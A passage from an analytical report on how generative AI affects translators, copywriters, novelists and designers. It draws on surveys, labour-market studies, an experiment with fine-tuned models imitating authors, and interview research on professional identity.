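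Some cuts have been much deeper. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times (*How AI has de-skilled translation*) that a big agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, considers thorough checking "two or three times harder than pure translation work", for half the money. If he is right about his own texts, a fair rate for checking them would be at least as high as the old rate for translation.

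### What translators report losing

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, ran a survey in January 2024 that received 787 responses. Of the translators who responded, 36% had already lost work to generative AI. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that 43% said AI had reduced their income and 77% expected it to do so in future. The Bookseller reports that only 8% of translators had used AI because a publisher or other client asked them to, so few of them were then post-editing generated text at a publisher's request.

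These figures, like those for British illustrators, come from people who chose to respond. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), the Society of Authors approached its 12,500 members and other authors, so at most about 6% replied.

More recent surveys mostly cover pay and prospects. Girletti and Lefer summarise the European Language Industry Survey, which in 2024 recorded an overall fall in freelancers' prices for the first time. In 2025, fewer than half of the freelance translators surveyed thought their work was a viable long-term career, and 23% of freelancers were considering leaving. Confidence fell fastest among translators with less than two years of experience, from 69% to 41% in one year.

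That survey also had 29% fewer freelance respondents in 2025 than in 2024, so it may have missed people who had already given up translating. But in another European survey in 2024, about 70% of the 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same.

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a survey of members of Quebec's professional association for translators, conducted in November and December 2025. Lost work was common, and more translators agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered, 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and 53% were not. Nearly all respondents were certified and about half had worked for more than 20 years, so many of them had the credentials that ought to protect translators.

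Asked about AI in their profession, 44% of the Quebec translators had mixed feelings, just over a quarter were positive and about a fifth were negative. Their views were far milder than the near-unanimous dislike among the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, perhaps partly because translators are more used to such tools.

Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise student placements, almost half had become less willing to do so or had stopped. The group is small, but if others do the same, students will have fewer chances to learn how to find a machine's mistakes.

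### What Google Translate had already done

Surveys can't establish how many translators there would be without machine translation, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economic historians at Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translators' employment did worse in places where more people used the app, as we would expect if it replaced them.

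This comparison could mislead if, for example, people turned to the app because their area was already short of translators. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the app but should have no other effect on translators' jobs, and still found a negative relationship. But translators can work for clients anywhere. If an office in Ohio uses the app and stops hiring a translator in Texas, the lost work is counted in Texas, which would tend to hide part of the effect.

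The number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until around 2010, when growth slowed almost to nothing and their pay began to fall relative to the average, the Financial Times reports. The first losses were therefore mainly jobs that employers never created. Translators' share of American employment has since fallen to almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is now below the average for all workers. These figures cover only employees, so they leave out most of the people agencies have moved to post-editing.

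Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that when a machine takes over the expert part of a job, pay falls and less skilled people enter. The Financial Times found that many experienced translators refuse post-editing and that less experienced people are taking their place. The theory also predicts more jobs, but there are fewer. The most likely reason is that many clients no longer need anyone to translate or edit. More companies are reportedly publishing machine translations unedited.

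### From writing to editing to dismissal

Copywriters can go through the same stages much faster. At first the writer produces the text. Then her employer has her edit generated drafts, and finally someone decides the drafts are good enough without her edits.

Between March and June 2024, Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov interviewed people at different points on this route for *AI Rivalry as a Craft* (2025). One was a brand writer at a marketing agency for beauty and fashion companies. Her employer abruptly told its writers to generate every text with AI and then edit it, so that they could produce more. She found this demeaning. She now sometimes slips in a few paragraphs of her own, although this takes longer and her managers don't notice, because "it keeps my writer spirit alive." In Akerlof and Kranton's formula, the distance between her job and her idea of a writer has grown, and she spends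 extra time to reduce it.

Another interviewee, the owner of a publishing house for science-based content, had replaced the entire writing staff with ChatGPT. The owner explained the decision largely by the difficulty of managing writers, who missed deadlines, needed every edit explained and took rejection badly. ChatGPT, the owner said, would keep revising without anyone's feelings getting hurt. Writers care about criticism partly because they identify with their work. That attachment helps to make them careful, but this owner evidently saw it as a drawback.

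Publishers Weekly reports that in January 2026 Harlequin's French division, which publishes romance novels, stopped using many of its in-house translators and turned to AI. The job of correcting the machine text went to freelancers rather than to the dismissed translators.

These cases show that each step happens, but not how often one leads to the next. The brand writer still had her job when the researchers spoke to her. Employers may also keep editors for years if mistakes are expensive. They have much more reason to pay someone to catch a wrong dosage in a medical leaflet than to fix a dull sentence about lipstick.

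### Resisting the tools or redesigning the job

The study by Varanasi and colleagues covers 25 American writing professionals, including copywriters, journalists, novelists, screenwriters and paralegals. They had worked for 18 years on average and had known about generative AI for at least a year. The researchers chose people for their different attitudes to it, so the study can describe their strategies but can't measure how common each one is.

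Writers who resisted AI worked hard to be recognisably human. One who writes for search engines sends personal, humorous cover letters and switched to a profile picture that shows the writer teaching a daughter to write, so that clients won't suspect a bot. A journalist keeps a log for his editor of which articles he wrote himself and which involved AI. He logs investigations and features but not press releases or routine event coverage, which suggests he thinks his reputation depends on the investigations and features.

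Some protected their credibility by choosing whom to work for. The brand writer belongs to a group that shares a list of "safe" clients, and she believes a reputation for being pro-AI would end her career. Others marketed their writing as "boutique" or "organic", much as some illustrators now sell handmade work. A few learned related skills such as photography or graphic design, and the researchers report that this raised these workers' confidence and self-esteem. There is little other evidence that a response to AI can improve how people judge themselves.

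Resistance can also mean doing worse work. A screenwriter who once earned $10,000 for a script now gets offers of far less for much faster delivery. She refuses to use AI and instead cuts back on research and revisions. This keeps her in work, but it makes her scripts harder to tell apart from generated ones, which weakens her case for a higher fee next time.

Writers who embraced AI reorganised their tasks around it. One generates ten descriptions for a web page and combines the parts he likes. A freelance copywriter has it turn his angry replies to clients into polite ones. A paralegal sets aside two or three uninterrupted hours to write a business plan with ChatGPT, because she loses track of her prompts if she stops halfway. A client who sees only the finished plan may not recognise this work and may assume that ChatGPT wrote it in a minute.

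Some also used AI for tasks that they found difficult but that mattered to their profession. A marketing writer with a technical background used it to imitate the "bubbly" voice a client wanted, which he could recognise but struggled to write. He completed the job, but if he had practised writing in that voice himself, he might have learned a skill that the next client would pay for.

Only the writers who resisted AI seemed to work on their professional identity as well as their tasks. Poets and screenwriters tended to resist AI, while technical and grant writers tended to embrace it, and the poets and screenwriters probably identified more with their writing to begin with. The study therefore can't show that using AI makes writers care less about their professional identity.

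### Keeping the job and losing standing

Post-editing removes the part of translation that most translators value, which is the creative work of deciding how to carry a joke or a legal distinction into another language. A post-editor starts from the machine's version and often has no time to look for a better one. Čermoch says the work "loses all the parts that I love about it". In the Belgian survey, translators who refuse post-editing called it boring and uncreative, and some said it wasn't true translation.

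Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, tested whether it matters which tasks translators hand over to generative AI. They interviewed 41 translators, nearly all Chinese, and analysed survey answers from 268 who used the technology. Heavy reliance on it was associated with more damage to professional identity, especially when translators relied on it for tasks that require expertise. This fits Dowsett's idea of signature skills. But the survey was done only once, so translators who already felt less attached to the profession may have handed over more work. Its measure of identity also combined job satisfaction, recognition and social status, which can change independently.

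Credit also becomes unclear. If a translator corrects a third of a text, neither she nor the client can easily say whose translation it is. The journalist keeps his log to try to settle this in advance, and it works only because his editor reads it. Blame is much clearer. A post-editor remains responsible for every error she lets through, including the machine's, so she risks her reputation on work that can't improve it.

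The skill that remains is also hard to see. A machine might translate a contract of 200 sentences and get six wrong, including one that reverses who pays for damage. The translator has to check all 200 with equal suspicion because nothing marks the bad ones. She returns the contract with 97% of the sentences unchanged, so a client who compares the two versions could reasonably think she did very little. Some agencies make the same mistake when they pay translators according to how much they change.

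The client can't easily find out what a post-editor's work is worth by doing without her, either. If the machine has reversed the meaning of a clause in a contract, the error may cause trouble only years later, or never. Until then, the unchecked contract looks as good as a checked one and costs less. An illustrator who redraws a generated picture at least makes a visible difference, whereas a good post-editor mainly prevents problems.

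### Whether editing has a standing of its own

One can argue, however, that editing has always been skilled work and that post-editors are just a new kind of editor. Finding a fluent mistake requires knowledge of both languages and of the subject. Translated, a translation company with an obvious interest in the matter, argues that better drafts also raise translators' earnings. In its example, a translator goes from 600 words an hour for €24 to 900 words for €30. Both sides gain, because she earns €6 more an hour and the company pays a sixth less per word.

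The arithmetic is right, but most Belgian agencies have cut rates much further than that. Only 21% of the Belgian translators who post-edit for agencies were satisfied with what they earned from it, the lowest figure for any service in the survey.

Hourly rates are a better test of what clients think the skill is worth, because they don't depend on guesses about speed. In Switzerland, freelancers charge their direct clients about 94 francs an hour for post-editing and 90 for revising a human translation, so those clients apparently value the two kinds of checking about equally. Belgian agencies that pay by the hour also pay similar rates for post-editing (€33), revision (€38) and translation (€35), though only seven translators gave a rate for post-editing and five for translation. Much of the pay cut therefore seems to come from agencies' assumptions about how fast post-editors can work,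 more than from a belief that their time is worth less.

Belgian freelancers charge direct clients an average of €60 an hour for translation but €48 for revising another person's translation. Checking a text apparently earned less than writing one even without machine translation, so a translator who moves to post-editing takes on a role that clients already valued less.

Pay is only a rough guide to status, however. Girletti and Lefer cite research in which Danish freelancers earned more than translators employed by companies and agencies but ranked low in self-perceived status. In a Finnish study, literary translators had the lowest incomes of the groups compared but rated their own status highly.

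## Novelists and literary writers

Many novelists fund their writing with copywriting or translation, so AI can reduce their income without affecting their book sales. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey, 39% of British novelists said AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to in future.

Literary writers also took part in the most direct test so far of how AI affects experts' self-esteem. Researchers had 28 trained writers compete with AI models at imitating famous authors, then judge the results blind. The writers strongly preferred the human versions until the researchers trained a model on the authors' complete works. After learning which of their chosen passages were written by AI, several began to doubt their own taste.

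### What British novelists report

For *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, Clementine Collett (2025) surveyed 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing. The survey ran from February to May 2025, and she also held interviews and focus groups. Nine in ten of the novelists are traditionally published, and the rest self-publish. The table shows the novelists' main answers, taken from the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

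| What novelists said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely | 51% |
| AI has already reduced their income | 39% |
| AI will reduce their income in future | 85% |
| They know that companies have trained AI on their work without permission | 59% |
| They use AI somewhere in their writing process | 33% |
| They feel "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels | 97% |

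With 258 novelists, chance could move the figures closest to 50% by about six points either way. Novelists who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. But this group was less hostile than the visual artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey, nearly all of whom disliked generative AI. Among all 332 respondents, 80% agreed that AI benefits parts of society, and the novelists who use it mostly do so to look things up. A general dislike of the technology therefore can't explain the 51%.

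The 51% figure is a forecast by people who know a lot about novels but may not know much about AI. The 39% figure is closer to a measurement, but like the British illustrators' figure for lost work, it doesn't show how much anyone lost.

Respondents thought the danger varied by genre. Two thirds (66%) called romance authors "extremely threatened", 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers, while they considered literary fiction the safest. These percentages include the agents and publishing staff, and they reflect opinions about genres that respondents may not write or sell. The opinions are plausible, though, because romance readers often want a new book that keeps to familiar conventions, and a model can learn conventions from examples.

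Some novelists described losses tied more to their names than to any genre. They had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written, and poor reviews that mixed up their characters and looked AI-generated. A reader who buys a bad imitation may blame the real author, whose reputation then suffers.

### The side work that pays for novels

The BBC's *Novelists are worried AI could replace them* treats the 39% as a fall in novelists' earnings from other work. Cambridge mentions lost side work only as an example, alongside competition from AI-generated books, and gives no figure for its share of the lost income.

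Its share could easily be large, because books provide only part of most authors' income. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022. In the United States, full-time authors had a median income from writing of $23,329 that year, with an average of $12,000 coming from books, according to preliminary results from an Authors Guild survey. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but it suggests that about half the money came from sources other than books. Collett names copywriting and translation as typical sources, and the evidence of displacement is among the strongest for those kinds of writing.

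Comics artists seem to be in the same position. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026) summarises a meeting of writers, publishers and politicians, at which one participant cited recent research on people who make comics. In that research, 12% said they had lost work to AI and 24% suspected they had, and the lost work was usually the freelance work that paid for their comics. The participant warned that if this continues, only people who can support themselves will be left making art. Such a change wouldn't show up in sales figures for novels for years, because the books of people who gave up would never appear.

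### How an expected loss does harm

At least 46% of the novelists expect AI to cut their income but have not yet lost any to it (85% minus 39%). This expectation can affect their work now, because a novel takes years to write and an author has to decide whether to start one based on what she thinks it will earn.

Suppose a novelist would have to turn down £8,000 of freelance work to write her next book. She expects a £7,000 advance, and the writing itself is worth £3,000 to her. That makes £10,000, so she writes the book. If she comes to believe there is an even chance that cheap AI novels will have pushed the advance down to £2,000 by the time she finishes, her expected advance falls to £4,500 and the total to £7,500, so she takes the freelance work instead.

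Nobody has replaced her and she has lost no sales, but there is one fewer novel. If her forecast was wrong, she has given up something worth £2,000 more to her than the freelance work, and readers have lost the book. If it was right, she has saved herself £3,000. An expectation of loss is therefore partly harmful and partly useful, and the balance depends on how accurate it is.

The same calculation applies with more force to someone deciding whether to train as a writer. A student pays for a writing degree now and collects the benefit over decades, so even a distant threat removes much of the expected benefit. Menger argued that artists almost have to overestimate their chances in order to start, and a widespread belief that AI will replace novelists undermines that optimism.

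The effect on novelists may be limited. People who keep writing for £7,000 a year evidently aren't doing it mainly for the money, so a fall in earnings should deter them less than it would deter a copywriter. If AI also destroys the freelance work, the novelist in the example gives up less income by writing, though she may then need to spend more hours on another job to pay the rent. Some of Collett's respondents predicted a rise in experimental fiction, as writers try to prove that they are human. But her figures measure what novelists expect, and nobody seems to have counted the books they abandoned because of those expectations.

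Publishers can influence these expectations. In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Sara Lloyd, Pan Macmillan's Global AI Lead, told authors and illustrators, "We hear your fears and we understand them." A contract that barred their publisher from releasing competing AI-written work would probably reassure them more.

### Trained writers against AI models

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers aged 25 to 35. All but one had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, the standard American graduate degree in creative writing, at programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Several have since won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers.

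The task was to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. Writers chose the author, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. They received 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. For example, one task was to imitate Ottessa Moshfegh describing a narrator who keeps watching footage of the September 11 attacks. Three people imitated each author, producing 150 human passages.

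Three AI models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) then did the same task from the same instructions. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on chosen texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. They excluded from the training the passage that the copy would later have to imitate.

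The 28 writers served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 college-educated members of the public. Each judge read two unlabelled passages on the same subject, one human and one AI, and chose the better one. In a separate test, they chose the one closer in style to the original. Three experts and five lay judges assessed every pair, and the majority decided.

| Pairs in which the human passage won | AI working from instructions (150 pairs) | AI fine-tuned on the author's books (90 pairs) |
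|---|---|---|
| Experts, on quality | 83% | 38% |
| Experts, on style | 72% | 19% |
| Lay judges, on quality | 44% | 31% |
| Lay judges, on style | 53% | 20% |

The experts strongly preferred human writing to passages the AI wrote from instructions, but moderately preferred the AI's passages after fine-tuning. This seems to be mainly because fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which they had recognised AI text. Detection software flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions and 3% of those written after fine-tuning.

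Lay judges never shared the experts' taste. They preferred passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One of them read an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for his long sentences, and asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long".

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the same contest with 516 general readers. The two papers appear to share the same expert judgements, so they count as one test of experts rather than two. General readers chose the fine-tuned AI's passage for quality about 70% of the time. Across both kinds of reader, AI did better on quality for 28 of the 30 authors.

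That paper's main statistics make the preferences look larger than they are. Experts chose the AI passage for style about 74% of the time, or nearly three to one, but the paper reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is easy to misread as eight to one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and because the second is the inverse of the first, this squares the preference. On quality, experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time, and the paper's margin of error works out at roughly 52% to 63%. This is enough to show that the fine-tuned model at least matched the trained writers at this task, but not that it was much better.

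The task also favored the model. The fine-tuned model learned from everything an author had published, on average 583 times as much text as the instructions contained, while the writers worked mostly from 20 extracts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that their writers may not be especially good mimics. Young novelists train to stop sounding like other people, and a contest in their own voices might have had a different result, though there would then have been no standard for judging the style.

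### Doubting one's own taste

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages with the judges' comments. In ten of the pairs, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

One writer called the result "deeply distressing" and another was "pretty horrified". The writer who had felt confident in their imitation of Roxane Gay now had "doubts about my own grasp over language". Another searched their own work for something a machine could not copy and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?"

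Writers stood to lose confidence both in their ability to write well and in their ability to recognise good writing. At least one found the second loss harder, and was more disappointed at having picked the AI passage than at other judges picking it. This makes sense, because writers rely on their taste when they revise, repeatedly deciding which of two sentences is better. A writer who no longer trusts those decisions has trouble improving anything, and can't reassure herself by rereading her best work either.

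None of the writers had lost a commission, and no client or reader thought less of them. Their reactions are therefore unusually clear evidence that self-esteem can suffer even when income and status stay the same, which surveys of lost work can't show.

The interviews are weaker evidence about how much self-esteem suffers or for how long. The writers prepared by reading 15 comparisons that the human passage had lost and none that it had won, although human passages had won most of the expert comparisons in the first round. The planned questions asked directly whether the discovery had affected their confidence, which makes a yes more likely. The researchers didn't measure self-esteem before and after, or follow up six months later to see whether the doubt had faded.

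The doubt may also have been partly misplaced. The writers failed to recognise machine writing, but recognising it is a different skill from judging whether it is good. If the fine-tuned passages were good, the writers were right to choose them. The experts also agreed with each other more about quality after fine-tuning. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they went from 0.41 to 0.67, while general readers stayed close to 0.1. The experts seem to have shared a fairly reliable sense of quality, even though they were unhappy with what it had led them to choose.

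Many of the writers responded by changing their account of what writing is for. One contrasted writing for an income with writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", and believed that AI takes away what the process gives to the writer. Seeing writing this way protects a professional identity quite well, because no machine can do someone's thinking for them in that sense, but it protects an income only if readers also care how a book was written.

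### From a passage to a novel

The experiment did not test the ability to keep a novel coherent over 300 pages. It also did not test the invention of plot and character, because the writers worked from summaries of what should happen. Chakrabarty and Dhillon wrote that models of the time could not produce a thematically coherent book on their own, but they expected this to change and thought a person could already assemble one from generated passages.

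People have a financial incentive to use AI to write novels. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the trained writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the labour of turning the raw text into a publishable novel, which might well be most of the total cost.

Sales records provide better evidence about whole books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises another study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran detection software on 14,419 self-published genre novels and matched them with Amazon sales. Books with substantial AI text sold in commercial quantities and displaced books with no detected AI text from top sales ranks. None of them disclosed the use of AI. Since detectors can miss text from fine-tuned models, the number of AI-assisted books may be higher. These findings support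 what Collett's respondents said about genre fiction, at least for self-published books, but provide little evidence about literary novels.

Well-known authors are also protected because people look for their books by name. In a copyright case that authors brought against Meta, Judge Chhabria gave this as a reason to think AI-generated books were unlikely to take many sales from well-known authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say their results contradict him, because readers in their experiment liked imitations of such authors. But those readers didn't know who had written each text, and Chhabria's argument is about readers who do. Someone who wants the new Sally Rooney novel won't be satisfied by a stranger's book in the same style, even if she would have preferred it in a blind test. First-time novelists don't have such a following yet, and several of the writers were particularly worried about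 debut authors.

### Whether readers' preference for human authors protects sales

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they thought AI had written it or helped to write it. Participants apparently found such writing less authentic. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. Raj told PsyPost that the study did not measure the quality of AI writing, because participants read the same text under both labels.

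In a smaller experiment, *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude, credited to a human author, to Claude or to nobody. The ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI label, a gap of about 4% that could be due to chance. A study of this size could not have reliably detected a penalty of 6%, so its result is compatible with that of the larger experiment.

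The labels had a much larger effect on how hard readers thought the author had worked. Readers typically guessed that the human had spent about two and a half hours on the story and the AI about six minutes. Within each group, readers who thought the story had taken more work also enjoyed it more, though enjoying a story may equally lead people to assume that it took effort.

Lower ratings do not necessarily mean lower sales. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to read the beginning of a story and say how much money or work they would give to finish it. Those who saw an AI label rated the story lower, but they offered as much as the others and spent as long reading. Yet Stuff (2025) reports that almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI. This mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people whether they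 would pay extra for human writing.

Readers who prefer human writing may still buy an AI novel if it is cheaper. Suppose a human novel costs £9, an equally good AI novel costs £3, and readers value a novel 6% less when they know AI wrote it. A casual reader values the enjoyment at £12. For her, the 6% is worth 72p, which is less than the £6 she would save, so she buys the AI novel. A keen reader values ten absorbing hours at £150. For her, the 6% is worth £9, so she buys the human one. These figures are invented, and a fall in ratings doesn't translate neatly into money. But they show why a small preference might protect novelists whose readers care a great deal about each book, and do little for those whose readers get through three a week.

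Some of Collett's respondents predicted a similarly divided market, with human novels as a luxury and AI fiction cheap or free. The novelist Tracy Chevalier compared the two to hand-knitted and machine-made jumpers. Some illustrators already sell handmade work to customers who want it, but a printed novel looks the same whether a person or AI wrote it.

Readers can only act on a preference for human authors if they can tell whether a human wrote the book, and most can't. Dibia cites experiments in which people did no better than chance at identifying AI writing, although those who use AI for writing every day were much more accurate. He also collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, all non-fiction, and found that 4.4% of the reviews accused the book of being AI-generated. The book with the most such accusations faced them in half of its critical reviews but still had 4.1 stars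 out of 5, so buyers who looked only at the star rating would not have known about them.

A publisher that uses AI has a reason not to mention it if disclosure lowers ratings. Some publishers therefore label the books written by humans. Faber announced a "human" stamp in June 2025, The Bookseller reports, and Kevin Duffy of the small press Bluemoose Books plans one too. But anyone can print a stamp, and software that misses 97% of passages from fine-tuned models can't verify the claim. Readers would have to trust the publisher to know its authors well enough to vouch for them, and self-published novelists have no publisher to do so.

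## Designers and other creatives who use the tools

Most artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey never use generative AI, but many designers, writers and photographers now use it regularly. They generally report saving time, and most in one study think it has improved their work. They also have clients who can use the same tools, and many are careful about who knows they use AI.

The most detailed evidence comes from Dowsett, who interviewed 56 British designers between November 2023 and March 2024, and 44 of them again 9 to 12 months later. Their work included brands, apps, postage stamps and car interfaces, and they had 17 years' experience on average. At the first interview, some had never knowingly used generative AI, while others used it every week. Dowsett had spent 15 years in the industry and found half of the designers through his own contacts. That probably helped them talk frankly,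 but it makes the group less typical.

### Clients who bring their own designs

Traditionally, clients pay a designer for her expertise, and she passes parts of the job to specialists such as copywriters and web developers. Dowsett found that AI weakens the designer's position as intermediary, because clients and specialists can now do some of the design themselves.

One of his interviewees is an executive director of user experience, the branch of design concerned with how people use a website or app. The director finds that colleagues and technology partners now come up with their own designs without considering much of what a designer would notice. This makes early conversations harder, because they may think they already have the solution.

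Designers in the study took particular pride in questioning a brief to find the problem behind it. Suppose an online shop's sales have fallen and its owner asks for a new home page. A good designer might discover that customers are giving up at the checkout. But if the owner arrives with an AI-generated home page that his colleagues like, the designer has to talk them out of it before she can look for the cause.

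The creative lead at one agency has heard from clients who no longer want to buy animation because an AI tool can do the voiceover. A junior designer with a year's experience was excited that AI could open design to more people, but she also worried about the extra competition after spending £45,000 on her education. Both reactions make sense, since AI helps people who could never afford a designer but also takes work away from her.

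Designers also benefit from this wider access. A creative director said his agency already used fewer outside specialists. The tools let him do some of a retoucher's work, but they also let his clients do some of his, so the effect on his income depends on whether he saves more on suppliers than he loses in commissions.

### What designers hand over

Textbook accounts divide creative work into five stages: preparing, setting the problem aside, having ideas, checking them and producing the finished work. Dowsett found that designers used generative AI at several of these stages, and describes this as extending the creative process.

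To prepare, the creative lead asks ChatGPT to summarise long technical documents, and a creative consultant had AI invent sample customers for a project within minutes. Some designers use ideas from AI alongside their own, and many use it in production to extend the background of a photograph. Nobody described using it during the stage when they set a problem aside. One designer said she probably can't even be at her computer then and needs paper and a pen. Designers check the results themselves because they don't trust AI enough to send its work straight to a client.

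Dowsett did not measure hours, so "extension" does not necessarily mean that projects now take longer. One graphic designer thinks that a single request could now produce a mood board that used to take a day or so of searching. Somebody then has to check the result, so the process can have more steps but take less time.

Some of the time AI saves may be time a designer needs for thinking. Another graphic designer said AI can make you lazy because it skips some of the deeper thinking, especially when time is short. A client who knows that a mood board takes a minute with AI may well set a tighter deadline, and thinking time is the easiest to cut because the designer seems to be doing nothing.

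Designers can also lose some of their enjoyment of the work and the feeling that they deserve credit for it, neither of which would show up in their pay. The creative lead enjoys using AI less than creating things herself, and said something would still be missing even if AI were more efficient. A user experience director felt he couldn't take credit for a generated result just for "sticking the words at the beginning".

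### Using AI in other people's fields

Designers find AI less useful, and are less willing to use it, the closer a task is to the skills they consider most their own. They use it much more freely for work that belongs to other professions, a practice Dowsett calls "creative trespassing".

The creative director who now needs fewer specialists called Photoshop's AI features a lifesaver for extending backgrounds, but felt very bad for the artworkers, who used to do such retouching by hand. He said he would probably stop doing his job if he ever came to depend on AI for ideas. A head of digital design sometimes gets a brief at four in the afternoon and wants taglines by the next morning. His copywriter isn't always available, so he uses ChatGPT more and more. A graphic designer had ChatGPT write the search-engine text for her website and felt guilty because she knows a lot of copywriters. She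 thinks it's wrong to give a client an AI-generated idea, because the client is paying for her skill and experience.

Dowsett explains this pattern mainly by identity, but at least two simpler explanations are possible. One is that a designer has less to gain from AI in her own field. If her layouts rate 9 out of 10 and her copy rates 4, a tool that rates 6 at both will help her only with the copy. Another is that she is better at seeing flaws in a generated layout than in a generated tagline, so AI will look most impressive to her in the fields she knows least about. A copywriter may think the taglines are poor and the layouts are fine.

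Dowsett surveyed 209 creative workers before ChatGPT was released and found that the more confident they were in their creative ability, the less useful they found AI tools for creative work. He had predicted the opposite. Three explanations fit this result. Confident people may have had less to gain, they may have been less willing to admit that a machine could help, and the tools they were judging were much weaker than today's.

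Creatives who use AI to do each other's work can all end up no better off. Suppose a designer and a copywriter each pay the other £3,000 a year for work. If both switch to AI, each saves £3,000 in fees but loses £3,000 in income, and both spend time on work they were not trained to do. The designer still gains if she switches first, so guilt alone is unlikely to hold her back for long.

*Epistemic Flux* (Dowsett, Maiden and van Werven, 2024) provisionally suggested the link between closeness and reluctance after the first round of interviews. After including the second round, Dowsett made it one of his main findings. The pattern therefore seems to have held for most of a year as the tools improved, though it concerns where designers use AI rather than how much.

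Employers' expectations changed more clearly over the period. Dowsett notes that the World Economic Forum's survey of employers listed graphic design as a growing job in 2023 and as the eleventh fastest-declining job two years later. Individual attitudes changed in different directions. Jia, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Will potential threats persist?*, interviewed 18 creative workers and found that their attitudes changed as they used the tools, which brought stress but also more autonomy and a new idea of their role. Some of the Chinese digital painters instead moved from approval to criticism.

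### Protecting an identity while changing it

Psychologists call an experience an "identity threat" when a person sees it as harming the value or meaning of who they are. In a standard model by the organisational scholar Jennifer Petriglieri, people respond by either protecting the threatened identity or restructuring it. They might protect it by belittling the threat, or restructure it by giving it a new meaning or leaving it behind.

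Dowsett and colleagues found designers who, in the same interview, belittled AI's creative ability and expected it to change or eliminate their jobs. One said that AI isn't creative in the way a human is, but expected to go from "being the creative person to being a project manager". Another called AI's output "absolute hot garbage" but was pretty sure that it would keep improving until it made designers redundant. The researchers think the technology changes so fast that designers have to reassess the threat before they have finished responding to it.

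However, these statements don't necessarily conflict. A designer who believes a tool is poor today but will be good in three years should defend her current work while preparing to change it. Dowsett's later analysis may also overstate how inconsistent designers are. He told ChatGPT to look for at least five examples of inconsistent comments in an interview, then checked the results himself. Almost anyone would make some inconsistent comments while talking about a new technology for 80 minutes.

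In the thesis, Dowsett groups the designers' responses into three strategies:

- Some compete, confident that an expert will get better results from the same tool. One art director argued that people who can't imagine what they want won't achieve great results.
- Some cherry-pick. They let AI do the dull work and keep certain tasks for themselves. A junior designer said she would probably quit if she could work only on AI's ideas.
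- Others change course and stress what they offer as people, such as empathy and a relationship with the client.

Creatives can compete on their skill with AI tools only as long as the tools need expert operators, and software companies are trying hard to remove that need. Relationships with clients seem a safer advantage, but only when clients want them. For a small job, clients may like AI partly because they don't have to talk to anybody.

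The most ambitious response is to redefine what a designer is. An experience director expects to become a "creative conductor", who directs many tools to tell a story, though he admitted that he was still trying to hold on to his old way of working. The designer who expects to become a project manager describes much the same future but sees only administration in it, whereas the director still thinks of himself as the author of the work. A designer can rebuild her identity in this way only if she sees choosing and directing as creative acts, so that she still feels the result is hers when she no longer makes it herself.

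Dzhimova, in *Affective Reconfigurations of Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, also finds that creative professionals are defining their work less by execution and more by interpretation and evaluation. Some people have built their professional identity on AI from the start. Wittig, Eckhardt and Finze (2026), in *Constructing Professional Identities in the Age of AI*, interviewed 22 AI artists in visual art, film and music. These artists present themselves as innovators, describe their role as orchestrating and experimenting, and belong to new communities of AI artists.

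These communities matter because an identity is easier to maintain when other people recognise it. An AI artist's peers can appreciate an original experiment that traditional illustrators may see only as a generated picture. But the 22 artists chose this kind of work, whereas a 50-year-old brand designer may be forced to use AI. Respect from other AI artists also may not lead to commissions from outside their community.

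### What users say they gain

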